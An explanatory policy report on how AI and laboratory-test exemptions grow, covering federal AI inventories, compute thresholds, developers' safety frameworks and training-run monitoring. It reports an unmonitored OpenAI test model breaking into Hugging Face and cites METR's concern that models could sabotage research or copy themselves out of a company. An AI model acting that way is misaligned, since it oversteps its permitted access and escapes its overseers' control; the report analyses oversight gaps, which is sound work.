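Federal agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. They labelled 445 of them high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Another 110 were presumed high-impact but determined not to be, about one such determination for every four high-impact uses. The ratio was much higher at the Department of Homeland Security, which had 46 such determinations and 51 high-impact uses among its active systems in January 2026. Estimating how many of the 110 determinations are wrong would require examining a sample of them.

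Agencies reported 445 high-impact uses, up from 351 rights- and safety-impacting uses the year before. The share of the inventory in these categories fell from 16.5% to 12.3% because the total number of uses grew faster, by 69%. The lower share therefore does not by itself show that agencies relabelled risky uses to avoid the rules.

Much of that growth came from a change in reporting. NASA listed 425 uses, up from 18, and told FedScoop it had begun to include research and development uses it had previously left out. NASA now has one high-impact use. Without NASA, the high-impact share in the 2025 figures is about 14%.

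Brookings looked for reclassification more directly by matching more than 1,000 uses across the two inventories by agency and name. Of the matched uses that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it, while eight other matched uses gained one. In more than half of the 32 downgrades, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement tools at the Department of Justice. The downgraded uses included AI that helps FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first.

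The matching covers only 207 of the 351 uses flagged in 2024, because many entries lack a permanent identifier. Agencies may have renamed, retired or omitted the other 144, so the true number of downgrades could be higher than 32.

Brookings also found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing the risk. When a field is blank, the public cannot tell whether the agency tested its AI and forgot to report it or never ran the test. The high-impact label alone is therefore poor evidence that a use is receiving oversight.

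### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to their high-impact uses of AI or end those uses. Most had been preparing for longer than the year Vought gave them, because the 2024 memorandum had already required them to stop using non-compliant AI from December 2024, as Just Security reported.

An agency could meet the new deadline by doing the required risk management, switching the AI off or reclassifying it. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared their inventories with earlier versions.

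The Department of Energy relabeled its only two deployed high-impact uses, both Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as "not high-impact", which exempted them from the practices required for high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with an AI records management system. The agency's one remaining deployed high-impact use had still not met every requirement.

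The new labels may be right, even though the timing looks bad. A general office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights, and a records system may not be either. The agencies could have been too cautious at first and corrected the mistake only when the label was about to create work for them. If so, the deadline made the labels more accurate, but only where the agencies had rated the risk too high. An agency has no similar reason to look for uses whose risk it has rated too low.

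Veterans Affairs mostly did the required compliance work, or at least reported doing it. It filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including AI that assists with colonoscopies and breast exams. It also moved four uses from "deployed" to "pre-deployment" or "retired", so the requirements no longer applied to them. This serves the memorandum's purpose, provided that staff really stopped using them.

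A NASA spokesperson said that the agency's one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but according to NASA's own inventory, monitoring protocols were still in progress and the independent review was incomplete. The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had posted no updates when FedScoop published its article.

FedScoop found one waiver in use, which excused a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The tool searches documents for lessons from past work. The Department of Energy had labelled it "not high-impact", so it did not need a waiver unless the label was wrong. There are 110 rebuttals on record, which suggests that agencies would rather argue that the rules don't apply than ask for a waiver.

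### Later changes and outside reviews

DHS updated its inventory in July, more than three months late. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers to "presumed high-impact but determined not", according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. The agency gave no reason and erased the answers it had already published about the tool's safeguards. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the agency had done the work and then "deleted the evidence of it".

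ICE moved a tool that reads licence plates back to the pilot stage, although DHS said it had been operational since September 2025. Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices. ICE also removed the tool's safeguard entries, which had all read "in-progress". ICE may have scaled the tool back to a real trial, but it did not say so. The Transportation Security Administration made the opposite kind of change in the same update, raising a screening tool to high-impact and describing its safeguards.

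DHS had at least listed the uses in these examples, but the Small Business Administration (SBA) had left one of its own out of its inventory altogether. This was a pilot that uses AI to look for fraud in pandemic loans, which the SBA's inspector general examined in September. The inspector general considered it high-impact, but SBA managers said that it did not qualify, even though it could flag loans as fraudulent, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Vought's list includes fraud detection in government services, so the managers needed at least a written rebuttal to support their position. The project might have been exempt from the minimum practices as a pilot, but pilots still belong in the inventory.

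The SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including a better process for identifying high-impact uses. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the agency had published its first inventory only in March 2026. Officials could not determine why the agency had not published earlier ones, and cited missing documentation and staff turnover.

DHS has since given its chief AI officer much broader power to grant waivers. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reported that a directive that took effect in September lets the officer waive any requirement in the department's own AI policy, including its bans on certain uses, such as improper large-scale surveillance of individuals. Bowman objected that the officer could lift a ban indefinitely, without notifying Congress or the public and without independent review by the privacy or civil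 rights offices. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department already falls short of the administration's minimal transparency standards.

Any waiver under the directive must be consistent with the law and government-wide policy, so DHS must still report a waiver of a minimum practice under M-25-21. That memorandum's reporting duties cover only its own requirements. If the chief AI officer waived the department's ban on improper surveillance, M-25-21 would not require DHS to report the waiver.

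## Setting the thresholds below which AI models escape full evaluation

Laws on general-purpose AI models start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, whereas federal agencies exempt AI uses by arguing over phrases such as "principal basis". The compute threshold determines which models developers must test for large-scale dangers, such as help with making biological weapons. For models above it, much of the detail comes from developers' own safety policies, which determine whether a new version gets a full evaluation, a lighter check or neither.

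### Compute thresholds in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notification, it can argue that its model is an exception, for example because the training went badly and the model performs worse than others well below the threshold. The presumption stands unless the Commission accepts the argument. By contrast, a provider claiming one of the four conditions that exempt a system from the high-risk category decides for itself whether the condition is met.

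The Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold, based on evidence such as its test results and number of business users. Staying under the threshold therefore makes an exemption likely but does not guarantee it.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) sets a threshold ten times higher than the EU's. Since January 2026, it has applied to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report whenever they release a new model above the threshold. Only those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. The Act has no equivalent of the EU's right to rebut. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it to resemble California's law. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

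### Estimating a model's training compute

The usual estimate of the number of operations used to train a model is 6 × N × D. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments in its training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, as many large ones do, N counts only those.

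A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is 63% of the EU's threshold, so the presumption doesn't apply. Meta's Llama 3 70B, from 2024, was about this size. Training the same model on 24 trillion tokens would cross the EU's threshold, and training it on about 240 trillion would cross California's.

A training compute threshold is convenient to apply. A developer can calculate the figure before training starts, and two people with the same inputs will get the same answer. A start-up far below the threshold can tell that it is exempt without hiring a lawyer. But the danger depends on what a model can do, which training compute doesn't measure directly.

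Distillation weakens the link between training compute and capability. A developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher", and the student picks up much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. Suppose the teacher has a trillion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, which took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. It then generates 2 trillion tokens of training data for a student with 70 billion parameters. Generating the data takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 4 × 10²⁴, and training the student takes another 0.84 × 10²⁴. The AI Act counts both, since it includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, but the total is still under half the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

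| Model | Training operations | Above the EU's line? | Above California's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 70 billion parameters, 24 trillion tokens | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Yes, barely | No |
| Teacher: 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Student: 70 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens from the teacher | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

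The New York legislature's original 2025 bill covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

Reinforcement learning causes a different problem. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a program, and training rewards the attempts that succeed. Both the EU and California count this computing, but it can add a great deal of skill with relatively few operations. The first model in the table is 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations below the EU's threshold. If each token in an attempt takes eight operations per parameter (two to write it and six to learn from it), the model could practise on 6.6 trillion tokens before it reached the threshold. It might become much better at finding security flaws long before then.

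Computing at run time doesn't count toward a training-compute threshold. A model that reasons for 50,000 tokens before answering uses a hundred times as much computing as one that reasons for 500, and it can solve harder problems, but its training total stays the same. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, addresses this by requiring tests at the model's most capable settings. OpenAI also treats the results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because someone may later find a better way to use it.

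Exceeding a compute threshold is therefore a better reason to examine a model than falling below it is to exempt one. The Commission's power to designate smaller models partly addresses this problem, but the Commission must first find out that a small model is unusually capable, and the developer may be the only one who has tested it.

### What triggers a full evaluation

Developers' own policies also once used compute to decide when to test a model, but they tracked its growth instead of setting a fixed level. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, called for new tests at every doubling of "effective compute", which is compute adjusted for better training methods. Google DeepMind's first version aimed for tests at every sixfold increase, and Anthropic used a fourfold increase. All three have since replaced these multiples with a judgement about what the model can do.

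Anthropic's changes are the best documented, because the company keeps a changelog. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval for reassessing a model after training improvements from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval made teams put the frequency of testing ahead of its quality. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 let the company release a model under existing safeguards if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the danger levels. In February 2026 the company rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026).

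Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering every model it has released to the public. A model released between reports needs its own published risk analysis only if Anthropic determines that it is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose relevant risks the company has already analysed in public. The next report covers any other releases. A report can describe the situation up to 30 days before publication, so a model released the day after that cut-off could go about seven months without a published risk analysis. Anthropic also publishes system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests, but it holds Risk Reports to a higher standard of thoroughness.

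Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, approve the reports. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must also approve if the case for going ahead rests largely on competitors posing similar risks. Outside review is required only when the Trust asks for it, or when a model could automate AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes the reports for improving transparency but notes that they still depend largely on self-reporting.

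OpenAI's framework covers a new or updated release if the model has a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold and no existing report on safeguards addresses the risk. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and any significant change in how people can use an existing one, such as publishing its parameters.

If OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses a model, the new version ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in ability. This exemption applies only when OpenAI has determined that the original model is below the "High" threshold, the lower of its two danger levels. The exemption should therefore cover fewer new versions as models improve. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI placed its Astra model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first model to reach it, so a smaller model distilled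 from Astra does not qualify for the exemption.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. Management can reject the group's advice on safeguards, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, according to testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that is often critical of OpenAI.

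Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the most explicit screening procedure. Google conducts a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. A later version needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and if that improvement could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk. To judge whether a version has improved enough to meet the first condition, Google looks at the model's origin, size and scores on general tests, and may also run a shortened set of the tests for dangerous abilities. Google can apply the same screen to non-frontier models.

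| Developer | What triggers a full evaluation | What usually skips it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A Risk Report every three to six months, or a "significantly more capable" release | Smaller releases, until the next report | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | A plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that no existing safeguards report covers | Distilled, fine-tuned or compressed versions of models below "High" | The Safety Advisory Group, in unclear cases |
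| Google | The first external release, or a later version that could undermine the earlier risk decision | Later versions that pass the screen, and low-risk releases to a few trusted testers | An internal "governance function" |

Some invented numbers illustrate the case for a light screen. Suppose a developer makes 40 updates a year, two of which bring a significant jump in ability, and the screen catches 90% of real jumps and wrongly flags 10% of the other updates. The developer would then carry out five or six full evaluations a year instead of 40, and would miss a jump about once every five years. If the screen caught only half the jumps, the developer would miss about one a year. The case for a screen therefore depends on its catch rate, which Google does not give when it describes its own screen.

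A developer could pick a few exempt updates at random each year, evaluate them in full, and publish how often the screen that exempted them had been wrong. OpenAI already plans "periodic deeper dives" to check its automated tests, and these would serve the same purpose if they included updates that had passed.

The current policies are more flexible than the old multiples, and they catch a distilled model that has become dangerous on little compute. But they are harder to check from outside. An outsider could, in principle, have checked whether compute had grown fourfold, but can't easily check whether a model is "significantly" more capable, especially when the same company makes the model, sets the test and reads the result. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest version of Google's policy, makes the same criticism. It credits the update with adding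 a lower tier of danger levels and stronger security, but finds the governance section thin and the framework still reliant on internal judgement.

### OpenAI's changes in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI got such a judgement wrong. During testing, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

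OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023. It was still using the April 2025 version when it classified Astra in September. That version required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before releasing Astra.

Who does this work at OpenAI is partly in dispute. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists.

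OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, goes further than the 2025 framework. The company now believes that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It would like these documents to become safety cases, the structured arguments that industries such as aviation use to show that a risk is acceptable, but it concedes that AI is harder to analyse rigorously.

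In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, use by the company's staff, and release. OpenAI reviews a model before it moves from one of these stages to the next. It trains frontier models without an internet connection and can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

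Tying safeguards to stages of development removes some of the guesswork. If every frontier training run is offline, nobody has to predict which model might misuse a network connection. Someone still has to decide which runs count as frontier, but misjudging one model's skills matters less.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers another way to avoid part of an evaluation. Companies can follow the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. If a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process, the code reduces some of its duties. The comparison works roughly as follows:

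1. **Choose a reference model.** It must have completed the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office must have received the report on it. A model that was on the market before the code came out can also serve.
2. **Check what is known about it.** The developer needs enough information about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and must have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. A developer can normally assume that it knows enough about its own models.
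3. **Compare the dangers.** The developer must not foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
4. **Compare the scores.** On up-to-date, lightweight tests of relevant skills, the new model must score no higher than the reference model, apart from a negligible margin.
5. **Look for other differences.** The developer must know of nothing else about the new model, such as weaker safeguards or access to more tools, that could foreseeably raise the risk.

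Suppose a company has fully assessed a large model and now wants to release a cheaper one. The cheaper model has the same safeguards and scores 58% on a test of laboratory knowledge, against 64% for the large one, so it could qualify as similarly safe for biological risk. But if the company trained it heavily on programming and it scores higher than the large model on a hacking test, it would not qualify for cyber risk. The company has to compare the two models separately for each risk.

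Outside evaluators do not have to test a qualifying model for that risk before release, and the developer does not have to give independent researchers the same access afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update of its report. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets legal requirements, and the framework adopts this last exemption. OpenAI will also skip the update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

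A threshold that names a reference model and a test is a sounder basis for an exemption than a developer's unaided opinion. It also guards against gradual drift, because a model that skipped part of the full evaluation process normally cannot serve as the next reference. If a company could compare each model with the one before, ten negligible increases might add up to a large one.

The allowance for older models is the weak point, since a model on sale before July 2025 may never have been assessed in this way. This matters less each year because few new flagship models will score as low as a model from early 2025. It could still matter for small, cheap models, which are the most likely to use this route.

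The scores also measure only what the tests cover. A new model might match the old one on every biology question and still be better at carrying out a long task without help. The fifth step is meant to catch such differences, but it works only if the developer knows about them.

### Two disputes over labels in 2025

Before these rules existed, two companies avoided or delayed publishing safety documents because of what they called a model.

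OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model" and so would not get one. Critics pointed out that it was better at programming than some earlier OpenAI models that had cards. When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, argued that the model offered no new way of interacting with AI and was less intelligent than OpenAI's o3. The company also published some of GPT-4.1's safety results on a new website.

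Heidecke's argument was reasonable, since a model that is weaker than one already assessed probably adds little risk. But OpenAI released o3 two days after GPT-4.1, so the public could not compare the two when GPT-4.1 came out. A model with lower general intelligence may also still be better at a particular skill. A better test is the one in the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published on 15 April, which is whether the model could plausibly reach a danger threshold.

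Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but did not publish its model card until mid-April. Google said that the release was "experimental", that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. But it had already opened the model to anyone with a free account. In August, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking an international promise to be open about safety testing. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

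Google's "experimental" label was a weaker excuse than saying a model isn't at the frontier. Whether a model is at the frontier has some bearing on the harm it could do, but calling a release experimental doesn't change what the public can do with it. The label would have reflected a real limit on the risk if Google had given the model only to a few hundred testers.

Practice has since improved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, the day the model was released, and includes a section on use inside the company. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers a smaller update, which might once have had no system card, and reports on all three dangers in the Preparedness Framework. Google's current policy requires a full assessment before the first external release, except for low-risk releases such as those to a small number of trusted testers. That exception would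 not cover a release to the general public.

A developer can assess a model before release without publishing the assessment. California's law now requires developers to publish the assessment by the day of release if the model is above the law's compute threshold. It makes an exception when a developer shares a model with outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it, but it would be difficult to argue that this is the main purpose of a free public app.

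### Use inside the company

Evaluating a model just before release misses any harm it does earlier. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, points out that a model could sabotage research or copy itself to computers outside the company while only employees are using it, or even during training.

Developers have accepted this argument only in part. If a Google model reaches a danger level for misuse, such as help with cyberattacks, Google requires safeguards, such as monitoring, only for external release. If the danger comes from the model's skill at AI research, it also requires them for "high-risk" internal use. The distinction makes some sense, because a few thousand identifiable employees are less likely to build a weapon than millions of strangers are. But a model that pursues its own goals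 could do harm whoever is using it, and it may have more access to important systems inside the company than outside.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model that reaches "High" capability in cybersecurity must have safeguards against its own misbehavior before large-scale internal use. The framework also covers significant AI agents that only staff use, if they are a substantial advance in capability.

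Anthropic includes an internal model in its Risk Reports if the model could pose risks, through misbehaviour or automated research, that significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this covers any model that the company uses for large-scale research without human involvement. Anthropic's policy requires no published analysis of other internal models. The company may do more in practice, since its August *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review before internal use and automated monitoring of staff use and training.

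California law requires large developers to send state officials a summary, every three months by default, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public does not see these summaries. OpenAI applies its Frontier Governance Framework to internal use only "in some cases", when the concern is that a model might get around human oversight.

### Customers with less monitoring

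Some outside customers also get less monitoring than others. By default, OpenAI has logged what business customers send through its programming interface and kept the logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Approved customers can arrange "zero data retention", which leaves their content out of the logs. A hospital might ask for this because it does not want another company to store patients' records.

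The exemption covers only storage, so automatic checks can still run while the model is answering. But the developer can't go back later, for instance to read a conversation that caused harm or to search old ones for a newly discovered kind of abuse. Other Anthropic and OpenAI safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, don't depend on keeping the data.

Anthropic also exempts some vetted users from its classifiers, which are programs that block requests related to biological and chemical weapons. These programs can't always tell a vaccine researcher from someone planning an attack, because both may ask about the same virus. Without an exemption, the researcher would lose access to a useful tool, and the public would lose some of the benefit of the research.

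In effect, the developer checks the person instead of each request. OpenAI accepts "trust-based access" as one possible argument that a release is safe, provided the company can show that the people with access won't use the model to cause severe harm. Since 2024 Anthropic has also applied a different standard to trusted users and its own staff. It requires a combination of access controls and monitoring for them, whereas the safeguards on a public release must withstand intensive attempts to break them. Trusted users therefore don't have their requests blocked, but they should still be subject to at least some monitoring.

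The argument depends on how good and how recent the vetting is. A laboratory that qualified in January may have new staff and a new project by December, so an exemption of this kind needs a named holder, a stated purpose and a date for renewal.

### Monitoring only the more capable training runs

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks while it extended its monitoring, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The new system examines the model's internal activity at every token and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of anything worrying. Constantin reports that OpenAI made the system compulsory for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Training runs on weaker models are exempt.

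Monitoring a run adds about 20% to the computing it needs. This substantial cost is the main argument for a cut-off, but it is proportional, so small runs are cheap to monitor. Suppose a company has one run that costs $100 million in computing and 20 that cost $1 million each. Monitoring all of them would add $24 million. Exempting the small runs would save $4 million, a sixth of that, and leave 20 of the 21 runs unmonitored.

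Skipping monitoring may be sensible for a model far below the cut-off. Near the cut-off, the company relies on its estimate of what a model can do, and OpenAI had no monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because its estimate was too low. A margin would help, such as monitoring every run that might plausibly reach Sol's level by the time it ends. Monitoring a random few of the other runs would also help.

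## How exempt categories grow

The cut-off that exempts OpenAI's weaker training runs from monitoring is only a few months old, so it has had little time to change. Some older exemptions have grown considerably. The share of US medical laboratories with a certificate exempting them from routine inspection rose from 44% in 1993 to 81% in October 2024.

An exempt category can grow for good reasons: products may have become safer, or regulators may have learned that they overestimated a risk. It can also grow because companies persuaded regulators to leave them alone. A rising exempt share doesn't show which explanation is right, so to judge it we need to know how the category grew and what evidence came before each change.

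### Six routes of growth

The simplest way to expand an exempt category is to add items to a list, which leaves a clear record. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that certifies laboratories, exempted two more tests starting in January 2026. Its notice, *New Waived Tests* (2025), gives each test's billing code, description and starting date. Changing a definition can exempt thousands of products at once without naming any of them.

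| Route | Example | What it leaves in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Redefining a term | The EU narrows "safety component" in 2026 | A changed sentence in the law, but no list of the products it releases |
| Adding items to an exempt list | CMS adds two laboratory tests | A dated notice that names each test |
| Raising a threshold | The European Commission could use its power to raise the AI Act's compute level | A new number, but often no list of the models below it |
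| Relabelling a use | A US agency changes "high-impact" to "not high-impact" | An altered entry, visible only to someone who kept the old version |
| Splitting a system | One national contract for a school sorter becomes 40 regional ones | Forty exempt entries in place of one covered entry |
| Delaying a rule | The EU postpones its high-risk duties | A new date, but no list of the products that stay exempt afterwards |

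Relabelling and splitting are the easiest forms of growth to miss because the rules don't change. To find them, an auditor needs old copies of the register and a permanent identifier for each system. If a covered system disappears from the register just as its supplier registers several similar exempt ones, the auditor has reason to investigate.

Developers' own policies can change in the same ways. For example, AI companies redefined what triggers an evaluation when they replaced fixed multiples of compute with judgements about capability.

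A category can also grow without any change in rules or labels, simply because more people start using the products in it.

### Measuring the growth

Suppose a register lists 1,000 uses of AI, of which 800 are exempt. Over the next year 500 new uses arrive, 450 of them exempt, and the regulator reclassifies 40 old uses from covered to exempt. The register now has 1,290 exempt uses out of 1,500, so the exempt share has risen from 80% to 86%.

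To split the six points, first leave out the reclassified uses. The share would then be 1,250 out of 1,500, or 83.3%, so the new uses account for 3.3 points. The 40 reclassified uses add the other 2.7. In general, with N old uses, n new ones and r reclassified:

change in share = n/(N + n) × (exempt rate among new uses − old exempt rate) + r/(N + n)

Here that is ⅓ × (90% − 80%) + 40/1,500.

How much of the growth in the exempt share is attributed to reclassification and how much to new uses depends on which is counted first. Reclassifying the 40 uses before adding the new ones raises the share from 80% to 84%, and the new uses then add only two percentage points. Both orders are valid, but a regulator that switched between them could make reclassification look larger or smaller. It should choose one and publish the raw counts. It should also report moves in both directions, since a net figure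 of 40 could mean 40 exemptions granted and none withdrawn, or 140 granted and 100 withdrawn. Discontinued uses should be reported separately.

The 3.3 points from new uses could result from a rule change, even though nobody reclassified those uses, if the regulator loosened the criteria just before they arrived. An auditor can check this by applying the old criteria to the new uses, or to a random sample of them. If only 400 of the 500 would have been exempt under the old criteria, the share would have stayed at 80% without the looser rule. The rule change would then account for all 3.3 points, and the whole increase would come from decisions by the regulator.

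The US federal inventories allow a rough version of this calculation. Among the entries that Brookings could match, the net loss was 24 high-impact labels. Out of 3,611 uses, that explains about 0.7 percentage points of the 4.2-point fall in the high-impact share.

### Laboratory tests in the United States

US law treats a doctor's office that tests blood sugar as a laboratory. Under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) of 1988, a laboratory normally needs qualified staff, quality checks and routine inspections. It must also pass proficiency tests, in which an outside body sends it samples to analyse. Congress exempted a category of "waived" tests from all of these requirements. Once a test joins that category, any site with a certificate of waiver may use it.

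To qualify, a test had to be simple and have "an insignificant risk of an erroneous result". Congress gave three examples: tests that the FDA had approved for home use, tests so simple and accurate that errors were very unlikely, and tests that posed "no reasonable risk of harm" even if someone performed them incorrectly.

The first list of waived tests, in February 1992, had eight types, including urine dipsticks, pregnancy tests and home blood sugar meters, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's chronology, *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 Waiver History*. A ninth type, for measuring haemoglobin with a simple instrument, followed in January 1993.

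#### From a moratorium to automatic exemption

About 1,100 public comments on the 1992 rules concerned waived tests. People complained that the criteria were subjective and that the government had refused to waive particular tests. In February 1993 an advisory committee of laboratory experts recommended a pause until CDC had defined the criteria more clearly, and CDC stopped considering new tests for waiver.

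CDC lifted the pause after 22 months, in December 1994, "in response to public concern", according to its 1995 proposal for new criteria. It resumed under draft guidelines, before finishing the work it had paused to do. The 1995 proposal would also have required CDC to re-evaluate every test it had already waived.

In 1997 Congress changed the criteria. It made the exemption automatic for any test that the FDA approves for home use. It also added three words to another criterion, which now required only that errors "by the user" be very unlikely. Suppose a throat test misses one infection in ten even when a nurse uses it correctly. Under the new wording, those misses do not count against an exemption, because the nurse did not cause them. The House committee behind the change reasoned that the FDA already judged a test's built-in accuracy and that the edit would not alter "the acceptable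 level of user error".

Congress also replaced "no reasonable risk of harm" with "no unreasonable risk of harm". The old phrase seems to rule out any realistic risk of harm from a badly performed test, while the new one allows a reasonable risk, so the risk can be weighed against the test's benefits.

Not every change loosened the rules. When the FDA took over decisions on waivers in 2000, the advisory committee asked it to follow the criteria that the CDC had proposed in 1995. The FDA returned to them, according to *Growing concern about the quality of work done in laboratories*, an article in the trade magazine MLO. AdvaMed, the device industry's trade association, submitted its own criteria in 2003. The FDA issued final guidance in 2008, and a coalition with ties to the diagnostics industry was still objecting to its basic standard years later, according to Citeline's *US FDA Agrees To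 CLIA Waiver Process Reforms, But More Is Needed*.

#### How far the category spread

Nancy Anderson of CDC gave the advisory committee figures on the growth up to 2014. The table combines her figures, from *Waived Testing Background and History* (Anderson, 2014), with the latest count of laboratories, from *CMS CLIA Update* (Brandush, 2024).

| Year | Substances that waived tests can measure | Waived test products | Laboratories with a certificate of waiver | Share of all laboratories |
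|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 9 | 203 | 67,294 | 44% |
| 1998 | 40 | 608 | 78,825 | 50% |
| 2003 | 74 | 1,495 | 102,123 | 57% |
| 2008 | 84 | 3,228 | 129,219 | 64% |
| 2014 | 90 | 8,043 | 175,362 | 70% |
| 2024 | – | – | 255,549 | 81% |

The product figures count a test once for each name it is sold under and may include tests no longer on sale, so the fortyfold rise exaggerates the increase. Most of the new substances joined the list by 2003. After that the list grew slowly, while the number of products more than quintupled and tens of thousands of new sites began using them. Someone tracking only the list of substances would have thought that growth had nearly stopped.

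The pandemic brought many more testing sites under the waiver. According to Xia and Anderson's *Increases in CLIA-Waived Testing Sites Since the Start of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, CMS issued 52,704 first-time certificates of waiver in 2020 and 2021, up from 25,872 in the two years before. Among assisted living and similar care providers, the number rose from 446 to 5,352. These sites needed to test people quickly, and prior inspection would have delayed many of them.

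The method above gives a rough breakdown of the whole rise since 1993. The number of laboratories grew from about 153,000 to 314,895. If every additional laboratory had taken a certificate of waiver and no existing one had switched, the waived share would have reached 73%. New sites therefore account for about 29 of the 37 percentage points, and a net shift away from the other certificates, through closures as well as switching, accounts for about eight. But many of the new sites would never have opened as laboratories if the list had stayed at nine simple tests, so the longer list partly explains the 29 points too.

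The choice of what to count matters even more. In 2005, 58% of laboratory sites had a certificate of waiver, but they performed less than 10% of the country's laboratory tests. A hospital laboratory that runs a million tests a year and a pharmacy that runs 200 each count as one site. A register that counts AI systems would have the same problem, because an exempt chatbot with ten million users would count as much as a spreadsheet tool with ten.

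#### What inspectors found

Waived laboratories' main duty when testing is to follow the manufacturer's instructions. CMS normally visits them only for a specific reason, such as a complaint, so for years there was little national evidence on whether they complied.

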